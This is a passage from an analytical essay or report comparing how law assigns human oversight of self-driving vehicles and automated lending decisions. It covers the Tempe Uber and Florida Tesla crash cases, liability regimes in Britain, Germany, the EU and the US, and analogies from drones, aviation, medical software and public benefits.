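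Human review may also be useful in ways that counting mistakes doesn't measure. An applicant may want a person to hear her explanation even if the answer is still no, and the reasons that reviewers record can help developers find faults in a model. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, found that customers of a large European savings bank were more likely to follow AI-generated investment advice if a human banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not reduce the quality of the advice. But a banker who merely approves bad advice could make customers more likely to follow it.

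### What carries over between the sectors

The override calculation applies to both sectors once someone has decided how bad each kind of mistake is. Dell'Acqua's argument that people make less effort as the machine improves also applies to both, although the driving studies test attention more directly than the lending ones. A bank could reasonably assume that its reviewers' attention will fade unless its own tests show otherwise.

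The takeover times do not apply to lending, because they measure how quickly a person can respond to an alarm, and an underwriter's difficulty is judging a file that has no alarm attached. Carmakers also cannot use the procedure that worked best in Green and Chen's experiment, because a driver has no time to write down an independent judgement before receiving the machine's output. Private knowledge helps mostly in lending. Most of what matters in a driving emergency is on the road at that moment, although a driver may know, for example, that children often cross at a certain corner.

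Remote assistants, such as the agent who misjudged the school bus in Austin, assess one case at a time on a screen, as underwriters do, but have only seconds to answer, as drivers do, and may have less information about the scene than the car's sensors collect. Neither the takeover studies nor the loan experiments tested people in that position. A robotaxi company could test its agents by replaying recorded scenes with known answers, including some in which the software's suggestion is wrong, and measuring how often they correct wrong suggestions and override correct ones.

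Drivers are much harder to test this way in ordinary traffic, because nobody can safely put a hazard on a motorway to see who is paying attention. Carmakers and regulators will have to rely on simulators, test tracks and records from cars in use. Those records are most informative about a driver's readiness after something has gone wrong.

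## Who pays, and who is punished, when supervision fails?

When a supervisor misses a mistake and someone is hurt, the state may punish whoever broke the law, and the victim may claim compensation. Punishment and liability for compensation often fall on different parties. After a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test driver received a criminal sentence, while her employer settled with the victim's family and faced no charges. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, a jury put most of the fault on the driver but ordered the carmaker to pay $243 million.

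### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone inside.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicyclist and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside marked crossings, although its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its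 safety drivers had occasionally encountered such pedestrians.

The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking by one second in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash. Uber relied on the safety driver to act instead. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking system to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that it might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

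Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. Her phone records showed she was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a second phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

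The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Drivers in the takeover studies needed 2.72 seconds on average, so some attentive drivers might also have hit her, though probably at a lower speed.

The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Its cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The board investigates accidents to prevent others, not to assign liability,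 and federal law bars litigants from using its reports as evidence in a claim for damages.

Prosecutors in another county decided whether to charge Uber, because the local office had worked with the company. They found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" in a letter that gave no detailed reasons (Polk, 2019). By then Uber had settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). In September 2020, the local prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide.

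In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road, NHPR reported.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. The question is fair for the last 1.2 seconds, when the car was too close to stop. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road before then, and doing so would have given her more time.

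### The driver and the carmaker in Florida

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

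McGee settled with the victims' side before the trial. The case against Tesla, *Benavides v. Tesla*, went to a federal jury in Miami, which decided on 1 August 2025 that McGee was 67 per cent at fault and Tesla 33 per cent. It awarded $59 million to Benavides' parents and $70 million to Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). It added $200 million in punitive damages, which courts use to punish a defendant and deter others. In Florida, each party at fault generally pays only its own share of the compensation, so the award divides like this:

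| | Full award | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides' parents | $59.0m | $39.5m | $19.5m |
| Angulo | $70.0m | $46.9m | $23.1m |
| Punitive damages | $200.0m | None | $200.0m |
| Total | $329.0m | $86.4m | $242.6m |

The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on roads like this one, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane, but had done none of these.

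Tesla's supporters answer that these features were not customary in 2019 and that Florida law judges a product by the standards of its time. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, adds that cars able to brake for hazards outside their lane would also brake for nonexistent hazards and might then be hit from behind. It points out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's driver assistance. It argues that makers will stop offering safety features if they face huge awards whenever a reckless driver misuses one.

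The argument is more persuasive about braking than about the other two features. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a car whose assistance system tracked the driver's gaze with a camera and worked only on mapped motorways. A camera might still not have saved Benavides. A warning might have made McGee look up, but the car could have kept going as long as he pressed the accelerator.

The trial judge rejected Tesla's objections to the verdict on 19 February 2026, and the company appealed on 16 March (Tesla, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total Tesla would owe to about $170 million. The case was still pending in August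 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) concludes that blaming the driver may no longer work with juries. It partly worked in this case, since the jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to McGee. But Tesla had presumably expected a much better result, since it had turned down a $60 million settlement (Electrek, 2026).

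### Too much blame for one person, or none for anyone

In a 2019 study, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure and shields the firms behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish's examples included the Air France crash of 2009, after which public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them out of practice and then returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

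Vasquez fits this description only in part. She had enough control to prevent the crash or make it less severe, and she gave it up to look at a screen. But Uber had built a system that depended on her attention, then removed the colleague who might have noticed it lapse. The NTSB says people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and that long distraction is a typical result of the complacency automation causes, so Uber could have expected some of its drivers to stop watching. The criminal case was unfair more because nobody at the company had to answer in court for those decisions than because it punished Vasquez.

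The Miami jury avoided that result by dividing the fault, which a civil jury can do by comparing the conduct of several parties and assigning each a percentage. A criminal court decides only whether the defendant committed an offence, and if prosecutors charge one person, no one else is part of the case.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias had raised the opposite worry in 2004, that nobody may be to blame. People normally deserve blame only if they could have known what might happen and could have prevented it. Matthias argued that the makers of a machine that learns from experience cannot fully predict its behaviour, while its users cannot control it. He called the result a responsibility gap.

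A credit model might learn from old records to mark down anyone who changed address twice in a year, and so refuse many women who have fled violent partners. This could happen even if the developers, validators and underwriters all did their jobs competently, because the developers never chose the rule, the validators' tests might not reveal it, and the underwriters might never see the refused files.

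One reply is that the organisation can be responsible even if none of its employees is. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for this: the organisation must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand what is at stake, and control which option it takes. The lender in this example meets all three. It chose to use a model that nobody could fully predict, it could have had people check a sample of refusals, and it can withdraw the model. It only had to foresee that a model trained on old records might contain some harmful rule that its tests had missed, not the specific rule about addresses.

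The same reasoning applies to Uber, whose system was experimental and bound to make mistakes. But it does not excuse the employee, who can be at fault along with the company.

Holding companies responsible also has weaknesses. Nobody can send a company to prison, and its shareholders or customers may pay the fine while the managers who made the decisions keep their jobs. There may also be a few failures that no reasonable organisation could have foreseen, and compensation for those has to come from rules that do not depend on blame.

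### Who compensates the victim of a crash?

Traffic law in several countries already contains such rules. Suppose an automated car swerves into a cyclist and breaks her leg. To win an ordinary negligence claim, she would have to show that somebody was careless, which is difficult if nobody was driving and the evidence is in the manufacturer's computers.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself and injures a cyclist, the car's insurer must pay her even if nobody was at fault, though it may pay less if she was partly to blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the firm that wrote the software. If the car's owner failed to install an update that he knew was critical for safety, the insurer must still pay the cyclist but might be able to reclaim the money from him.

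The person in the driving seat can also claim for injuries, unless the accident happened wholly because they negligently let the car drive itself when that was not appropriate. The Act does not cover someone hit by a car with level 2 assistance, who has to claim against the driver in the usual way.

In Germany, the vehicle's keeper must compensate the cyclist without proof of fault, unless force majeure caused the accident. The keeper must carry insurance, and the cyclist can claim directly from the insurer. This rule has applied to ordinary cars for more than a century, so lawmakers had little to change for automated ones. They doubled the limit on the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries to €10 million if the automated system caused the harm, and they required the keeper of a driverless vehicle to insure the technical supervisor too. The driver of a level 3 car is also liable unless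 he proves that he was not at fault.

Under both systems, victims are paid first, and firms that can afford the dispute argue about the cause afterwards. To pass on the cost, the insurer usually has to show that the product was defective. In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes that easier for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive treats software as a product, whether or not it is built into a car. A manufacturer is liable for defects without proof of carelessness, including defects that its later updates introduce or that it fails to fix with a safety update. Courts can order it to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they must presume that the product was defective. These evidence rules matter because the manufacturer usually holds the crash data. According to Electrek, the judge in the Florida case penalised Tesla after an independent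 researcher recovered data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

The directive also differs from Florida law in how it treats a careless driver. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation and can then seek a contribution from the third party. If a European court had accepted the Miami jury's findings and agreed that the car was defective, Tesla would have owed the victims 100 per cent of their losses instead of 33 per cent. But the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, and European courts award much less for grief and pain, so the total would almost certainly have been far lower.

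### Why a refused borrower seldom wins damages

The Product Liability Directive will not help someone who is refused a loan because of a faulty model. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, could have helped. In a lawsuit over a high-risk system, it would have let a court order the firm to disclose evidence about the system and, under certain conditions, presume that the firm's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the member states failed to agree on it.

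Under Article 82 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, anyone who suffers financial or other harm from a breach of its rules can demand compensation from the firm responsible. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that the harm need not be serious. But the claimant must prove that the harm occurred and that the breach caused it.

The applicant whom the bank refused because of a phone bill she had already paid first has to discover the error. She then has to show that she would have received the loan without it, but the corrected score would only have sent her application to an underwriter, who could still have refused. Nobody has a right to a loan, so she may have lost only a chance of getting one.

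Even if she proves that the bank would have approved her, her loss may be small. Suppose she wanted €8,000 over four years at 7 per cent interest and had to borrow from another lender at 11 per cent. The refusal cost her about €730, which is less than many lawyers would charge to prove it. If nobody would lend to her and she lost a job because she had no car, her loss is much greater, but the bank will argue that she could have taken the bus or found other work.

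In the United States, a lender is liable for a discriminatory loan refusal whether its own staff or an outside vendor built the model. An applicant who wins a claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act can recover her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and the lender must pay her legal costs, which makes small claims more worthwhile. However, she still has to show that the lender broke the law, and an honest mistake, such as one about a phone bill, does not count as discrimination.

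American law on credit reports goes further. If a credit bureau wilfully breaks the rules, it can owe each person fixed damages of $100 to $1,000. Claimants must show real harm, but they need not prove how much they lost. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a report from the credit bureau TransUnion wrongly suggested that he might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that only 1,853 of them could claim damages for the alerts, because TransUnion had sent misleading reports about them to businesses, while the alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in its files.

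### Who has a reason to supervise well?

A liability rule improves supervision only if the cost of failure falls on someone who can reduce the risk. Suppose a company tests 50 self-driving cars. Putting a second safety driver in each would cost $4 million a year and cut the yearly risk of a fatal crash from 10 per cent to 4. If a fatal crash costs the company $20 million, the second drivers save it an average of $1.2 million a year, so a company concerned only with money will not hire them. If it expects a crash to cost $243 million, they save it about $14.6 million a year. The chance that a prosecutor will charge the driver barely affects this calculation.

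That prospect may do little to make drivers more careful, since even the danger of killing someone did not keep Vasquez's eyes on the road. The company could do more to prevent a crash. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second employee back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed cameras that raise an alert when a driver looks away for several seconds. It could have taken the first two steps at any time before the crash.

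Large awards can also discourage carmakers from offering systems that make roads safer. A carmaker might respond to the Miami verdict by adding a driver camera or by dropping its assistance system. Dropping the system would make roads safer only if it causes more crashes than it prevents, and a jury that hears about one crash is badly placed to judge that.

British insurers will be better placed, because they will see many claims. An insurer that notices cars with one version of the software crashing more often can charge more to cover them or claim against the developer. But recovering £3,000 for a dented door may cost more than it brings in. If insurers don't pursue such claims, owners will pay for the damage through higher premiums, though they cannot repair the software. The user-in-charge has immunity for how the car drives and so has little legal reason to supervise it, as Parliament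 intended.

The German rule works best for fleets. A robotaxi company that is the keeper of its vehicles also maintains them and arranges their technical supervision, so it can reduce the crashes it pays for. A private keeper can do little more than maintain the car and install updates, and depends on the insurer to pressure the manufacturer.

In lending, damages give a bank hardly any reason to look for wrongful refusals. If a model wrongly refuses 500 people a month and each loses €730, they lose €365,000 in total. If one in a thousand claims successfully, the bank pays an average of €365 a month, perhaps the price of a day or two of an underwriter's time. A single bad loan costs it far more, so it has a much stronger reason to avoid approving applicants it should refuse. Consumer groups could change this by combining many small claims in one action, but they would first have to find people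 who do not know they were wrongly refused.

Most of the pressure therefore has to come from public authorities. A data protection authority can fine a firm up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Authorities can also compare thousands of refusals and find a pattern that no applicant could see from a single letter. The Massachusetts attorney general alleged such a pattern in the Earnest case. But a bank that expects an inspection once in ten years can save money on reviews for most of that time. A fine also does not give the refused applicants their loans.

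## Why do the two sectors divide the duty differently?

Compensation cannot bring back someone a car has killed, so traffic law concentrates on preventing the crash. Credit law leaves more of the correction until after the refusal. One explanation is that crashes and refusals are different kinds of harm and need different supervision. Another is that lawmakers in each sector extended the rules they already had. National rules vary, but the usual pattern looks like this:

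| Question | Self-driving vehicles | Automated lending |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the duty? | The maker and the operator, often with a driver or named supervisor | The lender, and in the EU also the credit bureau or the model's provider |
| What is the task? | Keep the vehicle safe, and take over or help when it cannot cope | Check the model, explain refusals and review those that applicants contest |
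| When? | Before sale and throughout each journey, sometimes within seconds | Before launch, at intervals afterwards, and in the days or weeks after a refusal |
| With what power? | Steer or stop the vehicle, approve a manoeuvre, update the software | Correct the data, reverse the refusal, move the cut-off, withdraw the model |
| What follows from failure? | Prosecution, damages or loss of a permit | Fines and orders from regulators, occasionally damages |

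Both sectors check systems before use, and a carmaker's safety case has much in common with a bank's validation report. The sectors differ more once the system is running. Vehicle law often requires somebody to be ready to help at any moment, whereas review of a loan decision often begins only when the applicant objects.

### What the kind of harm predicts

The most obvious difference between the sectors is time. When a car is seconds away from a problem, nobody can study it at length, so either someone must already be prepared to act or the maker must have built a car that can handle the problem without help. If time shapes the law, we would expect it to place duties on makers before the journey and on whoever can intervene during it. When a lending decision can wait, a person has time to study it first or reconsider it later.

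German law fits this prediction even within a single journey. A driverless vehicle needs no approval while it is moving normally, but once it has stopped and there is time to think, a technical supervisor must approve certain manoeuvres.

Time pressure explains less about how the duty is divided in lending. Online lenders choose to answer in seconds, although American law would normally allow them 30 days. Lawmakers could require an employee to read every file before a refusal. They usually don't, partly because of the cost and partly because a lender can correct a wrong refusal later.

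How well that second reason holds depends on the loan. Someone who wanted a used car can probably find another one, but a family that loses a house to another buyer while the bank reconsiders cannot get it back. The Consumer Credit Directive grants its right to a human review mainly to people who borrow smaller sums and generally excludes mortgages, so the protection is not strongest where the harm is hardest to reverse. The EU had already regulated mortgages in a separate directive in 2014, which probably explains the exclusion better than any view about the harm.

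Mistakes are also easier to see on the road than in lending. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, a paper by researchers in Oxford and Bristol, compares two ways an automated light rail system might go wrong. Anyone on the platform can see a physical failure, but if the system charged certain passengers higher fares, the problem might go unnoticed until someone compared what people had paid. A supervisor who can step in and an authority that collects incident reports are more useful when failures are visible. For hidden failures, explanations and audits work better, because explanations give each person something to check and audits compare many cases.

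One system can fail in both ways. A robotaxi service that never crashes might still make passengers in poorer districts wait longer than others. Remote agents who respond to one car at a time would not notice the disparity, and vehicle rules that mainly concern safety would do little to reveal it.

Supervisors and regulators also need to know what counts as a mistake. If a car passes a school bus that has its stop arms out, that is a mistake even if nobody is hurt. It is rarely as clear whether a single loan was a mistake. If a bank lends to 100 people who each have a 5 per cent chance of defaulting, about five will default even if every decision to lend was sound. An agreed standard for driving lets an authority test vehicles before approving them and lets police report violations. Without such a standard, lawmakers tend to regulate the procedure instead, by requiring lenders to give reasons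 or hear the applicant's side.

The division of the duty also depends on the affected person's position. A refused applicant has dealt with the bank, receives a letter and can reply. A pedestrian has no dealings with the company whose car is approaching and cannot ask for a review before it arrives. We would therefore expect review on request in lending and more reliance on public authorities in traffic, which is roughly what exists. But lawmakers partly created the applicant's advantage. In 1976, Congress required American lenders to give reasons for refusals, and an applicant who gets no reasons has little to contest. Crootof and colleagues accordingly include the legal definition of a harm, and of who may sue over it, among the things that shape human oversight.

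Some harm is visible only in statistics for whole groups, so we would expect statistical audits like the yearly tests in the Earnest settlement. We would expect audits of cars for the same reason. Anyone can see a crash, but it takes statistics to show whether a system crashes more often than human drivers do. The Dutch record of Tesla's system is still too short to show this for fatal crashes.

### What history adds

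Vehicle law grew out of licensing drivers and approving vehicle types. When automation arrived, drivers were already responsible for their vehicles, and an authority already tested those vehicles. In lending, examiners already inspected banks, lenders explained refusals, and people had rights over their own data. These arrangements came from banking supervision, rules against discrimination and data protection.

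Comparing countries helps to separate the effect of history from the effect of the kind of harm. A wrongly refused car loan does much the same damage in Ohio as in Austria, and is just as hard to detect. The kind of harm therefore cannot explain why the Austrian applicant can ask for human intervention, while federal law entitles the Ohio applicant only to reasons for the refusal. Congress wanted to expose discrimination, and a lender's stated reasons are useful evidence for doing so. The European right comes from a French law that limited how far courts could let machines judge people.

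History also seems to have mattered more than the type of harm in the EU's AI Act. Crootof and colleagues found it odd that the 2021 draft used a product-safety framework to address harm to fundamental rights, such as an affront to dignity. The final Act still places extensive duties on the developer of a credit model before anyone uses it. The harm from credit scoring is slow and disputable, which would have justified more emphasis on explanation and audit, but EU officials had a well-developed method for regulating unsafe products and applied it to credit scores.

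Crootof and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that human oversight is generally meant to protect dignity in data protection law and to reduce risk in the AI Act. A European lender may therefore have to satisfy both aims. An employee who listens patiently to a refused applicant may respect her dignity but be poor at finding faults in the model.

History and the kind of harm are hard to separate completely, because earlier lawmakers were responding to harm too. Crootof and colleagues describe three fields in which American regulators have dealt well with people who work alongside complex machines: railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. All three are dangerous and have expert agencies. The rail agency requires designers of automatic train-stopping systems to give the driver adequate warning before she must act. Companies must also record their assumptions about human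 performance so that someone can check them later. The danger explains why the agency exists, and the agency's long experience helps explain its detailed rules.

### Drones and airliners

American aviation law has traditionally placed the duty on the pilot. eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the federal rule for crewed aircraft, makes the pilot "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation and gives the pilot final authority over it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used almost the same words for small drones in eCFR's *Remote pilot in command* (2016). A two-kilogram drone that carries nobody poses a very different danger from an airliner, so the drone rule probably follows tradition.

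In August 2025, the FAA proposed a different arrangement for drones that fly beyond the sight of the people running them. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. Makers would test their drones against industry standards and keep records of their continued safety, while operators would report incidents such as a loss of control. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as shifting the compliance burden from individual pilots to the organisation.

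This is close to what one would expect from the kind of harm involved, since a person who cannot see the drone has to rely on what the maker and operator prepared in advance. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry groups objected that coordinators would give high-level commands through software instead of controlling the drone directly. Robotaxi companies that use remote assistance without remote driving have made a similar choice.

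The proposal is not yet law. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that a White House office had been reviewing the final version since July and that the FAA's deadline was 7 December. Most commercial pilots must still keep their drones in sight or obtain a waiver, and they remain personally responsible.

The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, has combined the two approaches for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft, requiring a certificate for the operator and licences for the remote pilots. These standards have applied since 26 November 2026, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. The FAA's proposal mainly concerns flights below 400 feet, so greater danger at higher altitudes may explain some of the difference.

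Airliner crashes also show what can happen when a pilot has more legal authority than actual control. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had installed software that could repeatedly push the nose down if a single sensor gave a faulty reading. It had not told pilots that the software existed and had removed the usual way of overriding it with the control column. Yet its engineers assumed that the pilots would be the final safeguard, as *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* recounts.

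We would expect strict checks on the maker when the harm is this serious and there is so little time to prevent it. Aviation law did require certification before sale, but the FAA lacked resources and had increasingly delegated that work to Boeing. Boeing later changed the software so that it compares two sensors, acts only once and lets the pilot override it.

### Medical decision software

The clearest evidence that the time available for human review shapes the law comes from American medicine. Under a 2016 federal statute, software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the advice, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. In its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concludes that software for urgent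 decisions fails this condition because clinicians are unlikely to have enough time for an independent review. The agency adds that urgency makes automation bias worse.

For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same program predicted such a problem within the next 24 hours, the agency would regulate it. The patient, clinician and agency are the same in both cases, but the second leaves less time for review, so more of the responsibility for safe advice moves to the maker. The FDA gives lack of time as its reason, which makes this rule stronger evidence for the theory than one that merely happens to fit it.

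Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A sensible test would compare the time available with the time a proper check takes. By that test, an underwriter who confirms 200 refusals an hour has too little time, much like a doctor in an emergency, although the bank could slow the work down.

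Time explains only part of the FDA's approach. Software that analyses medical images remains a device even if the radiologist has two days to study the scan. The FDA had regulated such software for many years, and still does because Congress kept it outside the 2016 exemption. Software that advises patients also remains a device, even if they have weeks to decide, probably because most patients lack the training to judge the advice. The reviewer's competence therefore matters as well as the time available.

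### Public benefits

Decisions on public benefits resemble lending decisions in that officials usually have days or weeks to decide, mistakes can stay hidden, and the affected person can complain. We would therefore expect oversight to take the form of explanations and review on request. But someone who lives on a benefit may be unable to wait for the result of an appeal.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they stop welfare payments, because a person wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on in the meantime. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed officials to stop disability payments before a full hearing, because recipients were less likely to be destitute and medical records usually provided reliable evidence. The Court applied the same constitutional guarantee in both cases, so the different results owe more to the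 harm than to the legal tradition.

The legal tradition still determines who has a right to a hearing. That right binds only the state, so a private bank can refuse a desperate applicant without one. Even where the right applies, an agency may not respect it. Michigan used its MIDAS system to penalise people without human review more than forty years after *Goldberg*.

A case from England shows how an existing law can direct supervision to the wrong place. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* draws on five months that one of its researchers spent with a team introducing software for a local authority's care service. The software searched care workers' notes for signs of risk and predicted which older people were likely to have a fall risk recorded in the next nine months. Call centre staff then phoned those with high scores and offered help such as exercise classes or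 a home safety check.

The British version of Article 22 then in force restricted decisions based solely on automated processing, so the team discussed where a person should take part. It considered having a care professional read the notes of everyone the software had selected, or using a spreadsheet to remove people who had died or lived in care homes. Both checks would catch people wrongly included but miss those wrongly left out, who might never learn that the software had assessed them.

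Suppose the authority has 5,000 clients and 1,500 of them will fall. The software selects 1,000 people, including 600 who will fall. A perfect review of that list could remove the 400 who won't fall, but it would miss the 900 who will fall among the 4,000 people the software did not select. If staff phoned a random 200 of those 4,000, they would reach about 45 who will fall. They could also follow the sample over time to estimate how many people the software misses.

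This kind of sampling is well suited to hidden harm. The team instead looked for a human role in individual decisions, as data protection law encouraged. It also struggled to agree on which decision the software was making. Some members stressed that staff chose the care after speaking to each person, while a data protection practitioner argued that sending the list to the call centre might itself be a decision.

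### Where the explanations fail

The level 2 driver is the hardest case for the view that the kind of harm shapes the law. The driver has seconds to prevent an irreversible injury, and experiments show that people's attention fades when they supervise automation. This favours placing duties on the maker, and UNECE does require cars to monitor the driver. Yet traffic law still makes the driver responsible for noticing the car's mistakes. This is easy to explain historically, because the driver already had the duty before the car could steer itself.

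History explains the rules for level 3 cars less well. British and German lawmakers both started from the licensed driver, but Britain broke with that long tradition by giving the user-in-charge immunity for how the car drives. Germany kept a duty to take over without a request when the need is obvious. The cars and the possible injuries are much the same in both countries, so neither explanation accounts for the difference. Historical explanations can also be too easy to find, since almost any new rule resembles some older one. They would be more convincing if they helped predict when lawmakers will abandon a tradition.

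Both explanations leave out who influences the rules. CSIS notes that the FAA based its drone proposal on 70 recommendations from a committee that included representatives of two drone delivery companies, Amazon Prime Air and Wing. Such companies save money if their flight coordinators don't need pilot certificates. The proposal may still be sensible, but even though it suits the kind of harm involved, the FAA may have chosen it for other reasons.

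Both explanations also leave out whether the supervisor works for the firm. A bank can train its underwriters, limit their caseloads and dismiss those who never read the files, so lawmakers can place the duty on the bank and leave it to manage its staff. A carmaker has no such authority over its customers. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* points out that private drivers, unlike bus or tram drivers, have no manager overseeing them. Private drivers bought the system to make driving easier, so they have a reason to trick it into registering that they are paying attention. Lawmakers therefore have to regulate these drivers directly, through licences and criminal penalties, and require cars to monitor them.

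If this explanation is right, vehicle law should become more like credit law as control-room employees replace private drivers. Britain and California have already made most of this change, while Germany and Japan still assign legal tasks to an individual supervisor, even when that person is the operator's employee.

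## Which rules already apply across sectors?

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general law on AI, but it treats banks and robotaxi firms differently, even though both train their staff, such as underwriters and remote assistants, and answer for their mistakes. Banks will have to meet the Act's requirements for credit models directly. For self-driving vehicles, the Act mostly tells the European Commission to consider those requirements when it writes vehicle rules.

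### How the AI Act hands vehicles to vehicle law

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because of the product it belongs to or its intended use. A driving system falls into the product category, since its failure would endanger people and an authority must approve the vehicle before sale. Annex III lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

Annex I lists the product laws in two sections. Makers of products in section A, such as toys and medical devices, must comply with the Act itself. Section B includes the EU's regulations on vehicle approval and vehicle safety (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex I*, points 18 and 19). Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in section B products from nearly all of the Act. The current wording, from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), applies only the classification rule, a new article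 on testing and some final provisions to these systems. A carmaker therefore doesn't have to follow Article 14 on human oversight, and a robotaxi company doesn't have to follow Article 26 on assigning competent overseers.

The Act's final provisions link it to vehicle law. Under the European Commission's *Article 109*, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts detailed vehicle safety rules that concern AI safety components. The European Commission's *Article 107* contains the same instruction for rules on vehicle approval. Both have applied since 27 July 2026.

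This instruction binds the Commission, not carmakers, and sets no deadline. The Commission could copy Article 14 into vehicle law, adapt it, or conclude that a car that stops safely needs less human oversight. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles predate the Act and already describe a remote operator who helps the vehicle without driving it. The Commission will have to consider Article 14 when it next revises those rules.

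The AI Act's instruction to the Commission covers only the Act's design requirements, not its duties for deployers, so the Commission won't have to consider Article 26. The Act therefore gives it no reason to regulate how many remote assistants a robotaxi company employs or how the company trains them, even though a shortage of staff was a large part of the problem in San Francisco.

The division has some odd results. Annex III includes safety components used to manage road traffic, so AI that controls traffic lights can fall under the Act in full, while a self-driving car does not. Annex III also covers software that monitors workers' performance or allocates tasks according to their behaviour. If a robotaxi company in the EU used AI to rate the remote assistants who supervise its cars, the Act would apply to that software but mostly not to the software that drives the cars.

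### Testing on public roads

The new Article 60a brings vehicles slightly closer to the Act by letting EU countries allow real-world tests of whether AI in section B products meets the Act's requirements, including human oversight. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) named the car industry among those that would benefit from wider testing.

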